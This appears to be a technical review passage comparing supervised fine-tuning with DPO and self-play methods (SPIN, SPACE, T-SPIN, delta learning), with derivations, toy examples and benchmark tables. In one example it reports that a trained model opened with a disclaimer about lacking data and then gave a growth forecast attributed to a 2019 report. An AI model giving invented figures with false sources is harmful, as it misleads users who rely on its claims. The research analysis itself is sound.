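| Test | Starting model | Continual SFT, Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO, Open Assistant 2 | Continual SFT, UltraFeedback | Online DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
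| GSM8K | 76.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 79.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 tests how well a model follows general instructions by having a judge model compare each answer with a baseline model's. The length-controlled score shown here corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The other rows cover general knowledge, precise instruction-following, truthfulness and school mathematics. SFT alone achieved 95% of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 with Open Assistant 2, and 93% with UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical.

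The largest difference is 1.8 points, on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* reports that the benchmark has 805 instructions. If each comparison were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 36% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.4. The true standard error of the difference is probably lower, because both models answer the same instructions and the scores average three runs, but Pan and colleagues give no error bars. The 1.8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that online DPO is better, and also weak evidence that the methods are equal, because a real advantage of three or four points could easily produce a gap this small.

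Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, it would score higher in nine or more about 1% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because the same trained models were used for all five tests. Online DPO may have a small advantage, and more runs could confirm or rule that out.

Even if there is a small advantage, it need not come from the rejected responses, because the two versions also had different optimiser settings. The peak learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Under plain gradient descent, this difference and the factor β/2 = 0.05 would together have made the SFT steps 40 times as large as the DPO steps. Pan and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor in the gradient, such as β/2, has little effect. Noise still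 matters because it makes the gradients larger without changing their average, which makes AdamW's average steps smaller. Two methods with the same expected gradient can therefore train at different speeds.

Similar scores are also a weak test of the theorem. Pan and colleagues paired the same chosen UltraFeedback responses with fixed rejected responses of various qualities, a setting where the theorem does not apply. The AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 33.6 to 36.5, which includes continual SFT's 35.8. The experiment does show that the chosen responses alone could provide most of the benefit. A direct test of the identity would compare the average gradients, or the probabilities that the two trained models give to the same responses.

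### The reward behind source labels

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is only an approximation for human judges. For source labels it holds exactly. Suppose someone shuffles a demonstration and a model sample, and shows us the two responses y₁ and y₂. The probability that y₁ is the demonstration is

π*(y₁) π(y₂) / [ π*(y₁) π(y₂) + π*(y₂) π(y₁) ],

where π* is the demonstrator's distribution. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into σ(r₁ − r₂), with

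r(y) = log [ π*(y) / π(y) ].

The reward is the log of a density ratio, the demonstrator's probability divided by the model's. In the toy case, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and the rewards are −0.92, 0 and +0.92. When C is paired with A, the formula gives C a probability of 0.86 of being the demonstration. The table of pairs gives the same probability, since C is chosen over A in 25% of all pairs and A over C in 4%. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore fit source-labelled pairs perfectly even though nobody has expressed a preference.

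This reward measures how much more often the demonstrator gives a response than the model does, not how good the response is. C has the highest reward even if it is a popular misconception that the demonstrator often repeats. An excellent answer that the demonstrator never gives has a reward of minus infinity, and B gets zero however good it is, because the demonstrator and the model give it equally often. The reward also changes as the model trains, even though the quality of each answer stays the same. After the full step above, B's reward falls from zero to −0.06, and once the model matches the demonstrator, every reward is zero. Quality affects the reward only through the demonstrator, who may give good answers more often than the model does.

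### RLHF as imitation of the chosen responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, extend the imitation reading to preference training in general. They begin with an energy-based model built on the reference,

p(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) / Z,

and fit its reward r by maximum likelihood on the chosen responses alone. The loss for one chosen response is −r(chosen) + log Z, apart from a constant. Z is a sum over all responses, and they estimate it from just two, the chosen and the rejected one, with half the weight on each. Again leaving out a constant, the loss becomes

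−r(chosen) + log( e^(r(chosen)) + e^(r(rejected)) ) = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ),

which is the usual loss for training a reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then trains the language model to match this energy-based model. In this derivation the rejected response serves only to estimate the normalising constant. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* interprets rejected responses in the same way, and uses the idea to decide which ones to sample.

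The derivation shows that the two losses have the same form, but estimating Z from two responses can change the solution. Suppose both responses come from the toy model, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a judge gives C a reward of 3 and the others zero. C is then the chosen response in about 34% of pairs, so a model that imitated the chosen responses would produce C that often. RLHF with β = 1 and the correct reward would produce it 83% of the time. RLHF on judged labels is therefore not always imitation of the chosen responses.

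Preference training is equivalent to imitation when pairs are labelled by source, with the demonstrator's response always chosen and the reference model's always rejected. The best-fitting reward is then the log density ratio of demonstrator to reference, and multiplying the reference distribution by the density ratio itself gives the demonstrator's distribution. Xiao and colleagues use this to present DPO as density ratio estimation. The optimum matches the demonstrator only when β = 1, since full optimisation against a fixed reference produces a different distribution at other values.

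They argue that SFT usually does worse than RLHF, even though both imitate, because the two minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimises KL(demonstrator‖model), which penalises a model for missing anything the demonstrator does, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability widely. RLHF, in their account, minimises KL(model‖demonstrator), which penalises responses the demonstrator would rarely give, so the model concentrates on a few typical ones. With enough data and capacity, both have the same optimum.

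This explanation cannot account for a difference between DPO and SFT when the model matches the reference and the negatives come from the current model. In the toy case, DPO's first push is (−0.3, 0, +0.3), the same as SFT's, whereas minimising KL(model‖demonstrator) gives about (−0.32, +0.08, +0.24). If DPO on source-labelled pairs comes to favour typical responses, the tendency has to develop later, because the reference or the negatives are out of date or because the margins have grown large.

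### An earlier method of self-imitation

*How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already turned the density-ratio reading into a training method, generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL). GSIL trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses. The classifier's score is β log(π/π_t) plus an adjustable constant, where π_t is the copy of the model that generated the responses. With β = 1 and the constant at zero, the logistic version of GSIL is noise-contrastive estimation with a copy of the model as the noise. In expectation, its first training step also points in the same direction as SFT's.

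On UltraFeedback, using only the chosen responses as demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with logistic GSIL scored 31.8 on GSM8K and 36.6 on HumanEval, a programming test. SPIN scored 28.6 and 31.7, and the model labelled SFT scored 28.1 and 26.8. The SFT scores probably come from the starting model, not one that continued SFT on the UltraFeedback responses, because the 2025 paper lists the same SFT scores, to two decimals, on GSM8K and a science test in a comparison of preference-training methods. Without a model that continued SFT on those responses, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra demonstrations, which accounted for most of the gain in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

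Two other observations from the GSIL experiments are harder to explain as pure imitation. During SPIN training, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell below zero, meaning they became less probable than under the reference. Small SFT steps would have made them more probable on average. SPIN doesn't meet the conditions of the identity, because it keeps its reference and negatives fixed within each round. GSIL kept the reward of the demonstrations positive, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that this explains its lead in mathematics and programming.

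The other observation is that after GSIL training on the chosen responses from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the chosen responses in the test set about 60% of the time. A perfect imitator would win half of such comparisons. Imitation could still be the main influence, because GPT-4 has its own preferences, and sampling settings that favour likely tokens can remove a demonstrator's occasional lapses. But the result shows that a model trained only to resemble its demonstrations can produce answers that a judge prefers to the demonstrators'.

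The identity also stops applying when someone filters the model's samples. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of distillation in which the chosen response comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the student. In the paper's programming experiments, however, a student's answer could be a rejected response only if it failed at least one unit test. If A is the only wrong answer in the toy case, every rejected response is then A. With half the weight on each pair as before, the average first push changes from (−0.3, 0, +0.3) to (−0.8, +0.3, +0.5). It now raises B, which SFT would have left unchanged, because the unit test has added the information that B is correct.

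## The view that self-play gets more out of demonstrations than fine-tuning

Researchers who work on self-play fine-tuning claim that a model can improve without added information, such as unit test results, because training against its own answers gets more out of a fixed set of demonstrations than SFT does. Chen and colleagues found that a model's answers after SFT were still visibly worse than the demonstrations, and that more SFT on the same data did not help. They concluded that the model could learn more from the demonstrations by training against its own answers.

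### The two players in SPIN

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a game. The main player is a function f that should score demonstrations higher than the opponent's responses. The opponent is a language model that should produce responses that f scores highly. Generative adversarial networks have a similar arrangement but train two separate networks, whereas in SPIN one language model fills both roles.

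To see how, suppose f is already fixed. The opponent maximises the average score of its responses, minus β times the KL divergence from its previous version, π_t. This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward, so, as in the derivation of DPO, one can write f as β log(π/π_t), apart from a term that cancels. If the main player must have this form, then training it produces the next opponent at the same time. The loss is

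L_SPIN = E[ ℓ( β log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − β log [π(y′)/π_t(y′)] ) ],

where y is a demonstration, y′ is a sample from π_t, and ℓ is a decreasing convex function. Chen and colleagues chose ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), which makes this the DPO loss with π_t as the reference. A straight line would also satisfy their theory, but the loss could then fall without limit as the probability of the model's own samples went to zero.

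In each round of SPIN, the model answers every prompt once and then trains for two epochs (full passes over the data) with those answers as negatives. The trained model becomes the opponent for the next round. At the first step of a round, the model is also the reference and the source of the negatives, so the average update is β/2 times the SFT update. Any advantage over SFT has to develop later in the round or come from something other than the average update. If SFT had converged, so that its average gradient was zero, SPIN's first average step would be zero too.

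### Where the process comes to rest

Chen and colleagues prove, assuming that the model can represent the demonstrators' distribution, that another round of training leaves the model unchanged for any β if it already matches that distribution. If it does not match, they prove that for some β the current model is not the optimum, so training changes it. The identity strengthens this second result by showing that training changes the model for every positive β unless the SFT gradient is also zero.

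A further theorem describes where a round ends if training finds the global minimum:

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t × (π*/π_t)^(1/β),

where π* is the demonstrator. In the toy case, the density ratios π*/π_t for A, B and C are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With β = 1, a single round takes the model from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to exactly (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With β = 5 it moves only to about (0.44, 0.31, 0.25). With β = 0.1 the ratios enter at the tenth power and C ends up with more than 99.9%, far beyond the demonstrator's 50%. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the early rounds and raised β to 5 in the last one for stability. Real training stops well short of the minimum, so one cannot read its results off this formula.

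SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform. Self-play might reach the demonstrators' distribution with less data, or produce a useful model before reaching it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model better than the demonstrators.

The model's samples add no outside evidence. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classes SFT as offline imitation, where the learner has only the expert's responses. In online imitation, the learner produces responses and the expert's probabilities determine their scores. SPIN resembles online imitation in that it uses the model's samples, but no expert scores them.

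### What SPIN achieved

The starting model was Zephyr-7B-SFT, which is the open model Mistral-7B after one epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k. OpenAI's models produced the 200,000 dialogues in this dataset, although the self-play papers describe it as human-annotated. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of self-play using 50,000 prompts and their demonstrations. The average score on six tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Giving the starting model another epoch of SFT on the full dataset instead lowered its score to 57.23.

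DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached an average of 61.31 from the same starting model, so SPIN overtook it in the second round without using any judged pairs. Running that DPO stage after SPIN's last round raised the average again, from 63.16 to 64.05.

Two of the six tests accounted for 78% of SPIN's total gain. Scores rose from 26.76 to 38.97 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and from 43.73 to 54.90 on TruthfulQA, but fell by about a point on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. A sample answer suggests that the model had picked up the demonstrator's opening but not its caution. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstrator says it has no access to the latest data and points to official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer opens with nearly the same disclaimer, but then gives a growth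 forecast of 2.3% a year and attributes it to a 2019 report.

### Scoring each response separately

Two later methods, from overlapping groups with the same first author, try to fix what they see as a flaw in SPIN. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, replaced the comparison between two responses with two separate classifications. Write r(y) for log [π(y)/π_t(y)]. With one sample per demonstration, the loss is

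L_SPACE = −E[ log σ( r(y) ) + log σ( −r(y′) ) ].

This is noise-contrastive estimation with the previous model as the noise. The loss is the same as logistic GSIL's with β = 1 and no constant, so the first step of each round is, on average, half the SFT step.

The separate terms matter because SPIN's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap between r for the demonstration and r for the sample. Suppose training lowers r to −1 for a demonstration and to −3 for a sample. With β = 1 the gap is 2, and SPIN's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the demonstration has become less probable. The loss would fall by the same amount if r went to +1 for the demonstration and −1 for the sample. SPACE's loss starts at 1.39 and falls only to 1.36 in the first case, but to 0.63 in the second. Wang and colleagues found that the demonstrations did become less probable in the first round of SPIN, whereas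 SPACE made them more probable.

The SPACE paper proves that its loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators' distribution, and that a model which has reached this distribution stays there. The target is again the same as SFT's. One fully optimised round would reach it, so later rounds can help only because real training does not fully optimise the loss.

The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and ten tests, with these average scores:

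| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models, while SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. SPACE's final lead over SPIN's best round was 3.1 points on Mistral-7B but only 0.75 on Zephyr-7B. Besides separating the terms, SPACE has no β, which is equivalent to β = 1. If SPIN ran with Chen and colleagues' usual value of 0.1, part of the difference in results may come from β.

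Wang and colleagues also compared two rounds of SPACE, on at most 50,000 demonstrations, with SFT on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. SPACE scored higher, and SFT's gains levelled off as the training set grew. But the set of 400,000 is the set of 200,000 with every example duplicated, so the result at 400,000 tests the effect of repeating examples rather than adding new ones.

### Adding samples from the initial model

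Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, added a third response, y₀, from the model as it was before any self-play. Their method, T-SPIN, has the loss

E[ ℓ( β log π(y) − β log π(y′) ) + w ℓ( β log π(y′) − β log π(y₀) ) ].

The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest sample, and the second ranks the latest sample above the initial model's sample. Here β = 1 and w = 0.1, except that w = 0 in the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

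T-SPIN also drops the reference model. In SPIN, a demonstration can have a higher implicit reward than a sample and still be less probable, because the reward measures the change in probability relative to the reference model. This was true of nearly half the training pairs in SPIN's second round. T-SPIN ranks responses by probability itself, so the response with the higher reward is also the more probable one.

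However, dropping the reference changes the target. Wang and colleagues do not prove that T-SPIN leads to the demonstrators' distribution, and in the toy case it does not. Suppose the model already matches the demonstrator at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The first term is then smallest when the gap is zero for every pair, which without a reference means that all three responses are equally probable. Training would therefore push a perfect imitator towards (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With the first term alone and β = 1, the only distribution that repeated rounds leave unchanged is about (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), which is flatter than the demonstrator's. If T-SPIN beats SFT, it is probably not because it imitates more exactly.

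The average scores on ten tests, which overlap with SPACE's but are not the same set, were:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
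| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without y₀ | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations scored 44.17 on Mistral-7B and 42.01 on Zephyr-7B. Wang and colleagues therefore say that T-SPIN matches or beats SFT with 25% of the data. On Zephyr-7B it does so in the second round. But Zephyr-7B had trained on all 200,000 demonstrations before the experiment began, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much data T-SPIN needs. Mistral-7B had not trained on them beforehand, and T-SPIN scored below SFT on that model until the fourth round.

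T-SPIN's lead over SFT on Zephyr-7B after two rounds also depends on a single test. T-SPIN scored 26.98 on IFEval, the instruction-following test, against 19.31 for SFT. On the other nine tests, SFT averaged 0.24 points higher.

### Does SPIN's loss become constant?

Both papers explain SPIN's decline the same way. As the model improves, its samples come to resemble the demonstrations. In the extreme case where y′ = y, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss equals log 2 whatever the parameters are. The papers argue that any model is then optimal and training becomes unstable.

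This is correct for a pair of identical texts, but such a pair has zero gradient, so it doesn't change the model. Even a model that successfully matches the demonstrators' distribution will give a different answer from the one in the dataset on most open-ended prompts, just as two samples from the same demonstrator would differ.

When only the distributions match, the expected loss is not constant. Let z be the gap for a pair. The demonstration and the sample now come from the same distribution, so swapping them is equally likely and turns z into −z. The expected loss is therefore

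½ E[ ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) ] ≥ ℓ(0).

This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because ℓ is convex. For the logistic loss, equality requires z = 0 for every pair, which happens only if the model has not moved. The current model is therefore the unique optimum. In the toy case, with model and demonstrator both at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1, moving the model to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) raises the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.810. Chen and colleagues had already used this argument to prove that the process stops at the demonstrators' distribution.

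A weaker version of the diagnosis may be right. With β = 0.1, the same move raises the loss only from 0.693 to 0.694. Near the optimum, the average step back toward it scales with β², while the random part of each step scales with β. When β is small, this correction is therefore weak relative to the sampling noise. If the problem is this shallow minimum, a larger β could address it without a new loss.

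SPACE behaves differently when the two texts in a pair are identical. Its loss is then smallest at r = 0, so it holds the response's probability at its previous value. This may steady training, but the model learns nothing more from the pair.

The experiments also fit the diagnosis poorly. A slowly closing gap should lower scores mainly in later rounds, but on Mistral-7B, SPIN fell below the starting model in its second round, recovered in the third and fell again. In SPIN's second round on Zephyr-7B, the demonstrations still had clearly higher implicit rewards than the samples, so the model could tell them apart. (Wang and colleagues measured this on the training data, where memorisation would make the two easier to separate.) If y₀ helps by supplying a signal once the gap has closed, its benefit should grow over the rounds, but it was largest in the second round, at 3.1 points, and about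 half that in the fifth. Overshoot from a fixed reference and a small β is another possible cause of SPIN's erratic scores.

### What else could explain the gains

If SPIN has the same target as SFT, it can only score better by taking a different route to that target or by stopping somewhere else. It seems to stop somewhere else. Its first round made the demonstrations less probable on average, so any benchmark gains from that round cannot come from imitating them more closely. This counts against the view that SPIN is really SFT, but also against Chen and colleagues' account, in which the model moves steadily towards the demonstrators' distribution.

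SPACE's results suggest the opposite. Its gradient approaches the maximum likelihood gradient as the number of samples per demonstration grows. Wang and colleagues tried one, three and seven samples, and the average scores after three rounds were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. If SPACE's advantage came from departing from maximum likelihood, moving closer to it should have hurt performance, unless the benefit of more samples offset the harm.

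Extra passes over the data do not by themselves produce the gains from self-play, at the settings tested. If the prompts stayed the same throughout, as Chen and colleagues' description implies, each demonstration appeared fourteen times over SPIN's four rounds. But when they trained Mistral-7B with SFT for three epochs, the second and third added less than one point. They and Wang and colleagues also extended the first round of self-play by several epochs, and the scores levelled off below those of the second round. A new round changes both the negatives and the reference and, as the papers describe the setup, starts a new training run. Wang and colleagues credit the fresh negatives, but their experiment does not separate the effect of the negatives from that of the other changes.

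The learning rate is harder to rule out. SPIN's peak rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, falling to 10⁻⁷ in the last two rounds, but Chen and colleagues do not report the rate for SFT. A rate suited to a first round of SFT could easily damage a model that has already been through one. Regularisation is also hard to rule out, because SPIN and SPACE discourage large changes from the previous model and plain SFT does not. None of the three papers reports SFT with a KL penalty, which would separate the effect of regularisation from that of the negatives. When Pan and colleagues compared online DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses, SFT achieved over 90% of the gain.

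The quality of the SFT baseline may matter most. Two groups gave Zephyr-7B-SFT more SFT on UltraChat200k and got opposite results. The GSM8K score fell from 26.76 to 25.85 in Chen and colleagues' run, but rose from 25.85 to 42.25 in Wang, Sun and colleagues' run. The latter result is higher than any GSM8K score reported for SPIN, SPACE or T-SPIN on that model in the three papers. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SFT also beat every round of SPIN on both models, though with four times as many demonstrations. With the same 50,000 demonstrations, SFT on Zephyr-7B averaged 40.65, slightly below SPIN's best round and 1.9 points below two rounds of T-SPIN, which make twice as many passes over the data.

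SPACE allows a similar comparison, because the two papers share eight tests and report identical starting scores for Mistral-7B. On those eight, SFT with 200,000 demonstrations averages 49.6. SPACE with 50,000 averages 50.1 after two rounds and 50.8 after five, and SPIN's best round averages 48.0. SPACE may well need less data than SFT, but more data helps little on this dataset, where quadrupling it raised SFT's average on Zephyr-7B by only 1.4 points.

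Continued SFT can be such a weak baseline that a method could beat it without improving the model at all. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT on GSM8K's original solutions lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, from 92.5% to 83.09%, because the solutions differed from the model's own way of reasoning. SFT on solutions the model had written itself raised the score to 94.62%.

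Some of the gains probably reflect learning to answer in the format of the tests. Zephyr-7B scored 2.76 on IFEval before self-play, while Mistral-7B, the model it derives from, scored 23.63. This suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to properly answer prompts as the test presents them. When asked to write a thank-you card to an organisation, one initial model produced ten questions about it instead. When asked to summarise a poet's career, Mistral-7B repeated the passage word for word. Training on almost any set of direct answers would correct this, and GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA together account for about three quarters of SPACE's gain on Mistral-7B. Learning the format could also explain SFT's gains, so it can explain a lead over SFT only if self-play teaches the format faster.

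Chance may also play a larger part than is apparent from the tables, since the papers give no error bars for these averages. Both later papers ran SPIN for five rounds on Zephyr-7B with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, but the final IFEval score was 11.75 in one and 22.88 in the other. That difference is larger than T-SPIN's lead over SFT on the same test after two rounds. The GSM8K scores on Mistral-7B after two rounds also differed, at 32.85 and 39.67.

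### Tests on other models and tasks

The evidence for all three methods came from 2023 models with 7 billion parameters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tests a related recipe on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. The model had to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, with Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one. Adding DPO after SFT improved chrF, a measure of overlap with the original text, by 0.19 points with 97 pairs. The gain was 0.28 points with 65 pairs from sonnets that the SFT stage had not used, and zero with 325 pairs from the same 65 sonnets. The standard deviation between random seeds was also 0.28 before DPO, so these gains are hard to distinguish from noise. The study is a weak test of self-play because it used one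 small model, evaluated it on only 12 poems, and filtered the rejected continuations by their similarity to the original.

In a code-completion experiment, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that SFT on the chosen answers alone matched the best contrastive method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. Other models had written the rejected answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-play.

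Much "self-play" research has since moved to a different setup, in which a model proposes tasks, attempts them and learns from a check on the result. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found it concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where programs can verify answers. In one of their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained repeatedly on answers it had labelled itself. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, and further rounds helped little or lowered it. The early gains and later plateau resemble SPIN's, but this model labelled answers by their content, while SPIN labels them only by who wrote them.

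## The view that a difference in quality is what teaches

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other. Imitation and self-play, by contrast, both assume that the chosen responses are worth copying. In their view, the model learns a direction from the difference in quality, or delta, and can continue in that direction past the chosen response.

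The hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs makes a model's responses more useful than the chosen response, even though SFT on that response would hurt the model or at best not help. In these pairs, the chosen response is more useful than the rejected one, by whatever measure one cares about, but no better than what the model can already do. This need not hold for every pair, and Geng and colleagues also found pairs that made a model worse.

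### Why the update is no longer imitation

The downward pushes from a model's own samples cancel on average, but those from another model's responses do not. In the toy case, the first average DPO push on the logits (leaving out the factor β/2) is

(chosen source − model) − (rejected source − model) = chosen source − rejected source.

The model's own distribution drops out of the DPO update. Suppose C is the best of three answers and the model is already fairly good, giving A, B and C probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A weak source gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a weaker one gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). SFT on the weak source pushes the logits by (+0.3, 0, −0.3), and a full step lowers C from 50% to 39%. DPO that prefers the weak source to the weaker one pushes the logits by (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1), and a full step raises C to about 53%.

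### Weak answers over weaker ones

For a first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091, against 1103 and 1176 for the two Llama models they trained. The scores are averages over eight tests:

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
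|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The harm from SFT is much clearer than the gain from DPO. On the 8B model, SFT cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it to 26.3. The labels came from GPT-4's scores of the responses, so the result does not show what a model can learn from source labels alone.

### The bold-sections test

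In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues defined usefulness as the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for responses with an exact number of sections, then trained the same model on those responses with prompts that asked only for "bolded sections".

| Training | Average sections written afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
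| SFT on 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation of the chosen responses cannot explain the count of 81.1, because SFT on three-section responses lowered the count. The reversed pairs rule out that DPO on such texts raises the count regardless of which response is preferred. The pairs with equal counts rule out that DPO raises it even without a difference to learn from. This last result also fits the analysis of the average update, since the first update is zero on average when both responses come from the same source.

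The average of 81.1 sections also shows that the model can overdo what it learns. In one example it went from 5 sections to 89 by putting almost every word in bold, which scores very well on the chosen measure but gives an answer no reader would want. A preference for three sections over two trains the model to add sections without setting a limit, and DPO with a fixed reference can extrapolate far beyond the chosen responses. SFT overshot as well, averaging 24.6 sections when a perfect imitator of its nine-section training responses would write nine. A few responses with extreme section counts may have raised these averages.

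### The model's own answers in the pair

A third experiment includes self-generated negatives. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its weaker sibling, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each answered 50,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model in three ways:

| Training of the 8B model | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
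| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

In the last row, the rejected responses are the model's own and the chosen ones come from another source, as in SPIN, but here that source is worse than the model. If the training amounts to imitation, the score should fall towards the 3B model's 57.8. It fell by 0.7 points, out of a gap of 6.1. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the first average push, so the model moves away from the 3B model, and the score rose by 0.4. The imitation view and the delta hypothesis both predict these directions, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

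The differences are also very small, and Geng and colleagues give no error bars. Preferring the model's own answers raised seven of the eight scores, which is encouraging because they had tuned the settings on only one of the tests, GSM8K. But half of the net gain came from IFEval, and the score on BigBench Hard, a reasoning test, fell by 1.3 points. SFT on the model's own answers, which contain nothing new, changed the average by 1.2 points, more than either DPO run did. Side effects of training can therefore be larger here than the effect being studied. Geng and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the SFT change.

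The conditions of the identity also hold only roughly. Greedy answers are not a fair sample from the model, and Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response. With that change, even with fresh samples, the average push is the gradient of the average of 1/length instead of zero, so rejecting the model's own samples pushes it towards longer responses. The experiment also did not include SFT on the 3B model's answers, which would have given a more direct comparison with imitation.

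### Replacing a strong judge with two small models

The practical test used Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training. Its developers collected responses from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Nobody judged the pairs. The average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, against 63.0 with the original preference data. (The 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, a practice they took from Tülu 3.)

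Some of this gain could still be imitation. The 3B model's average, 57.5, is close to the starting model's, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with the starting model's 31.2. Pairs from even smaller models give cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages only 45.8, yet training the starting model to prefer its answers to the 0.5B model's raised the starting model's average to 59.3. Nearly 40% of that gain comes from MATH, where the 1.5B model is also better than the starting model. But on GSM8K the 1.5B model is almost ten points worse, and training still raised the starting model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

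Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured the gap in quality with GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale. The gains grew with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or the 14B model made the trained model worse, so a positive difference in quality is not enough. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the model's own, and both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers.

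### Reasoning models

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compared SFT and DPO on the same chosen responses. They started from a 7B reasoning model that had already been through SFT and used the Qwen3 pairs made for Olmo 3. The averages cover ten tests:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen responses | 83.2 |
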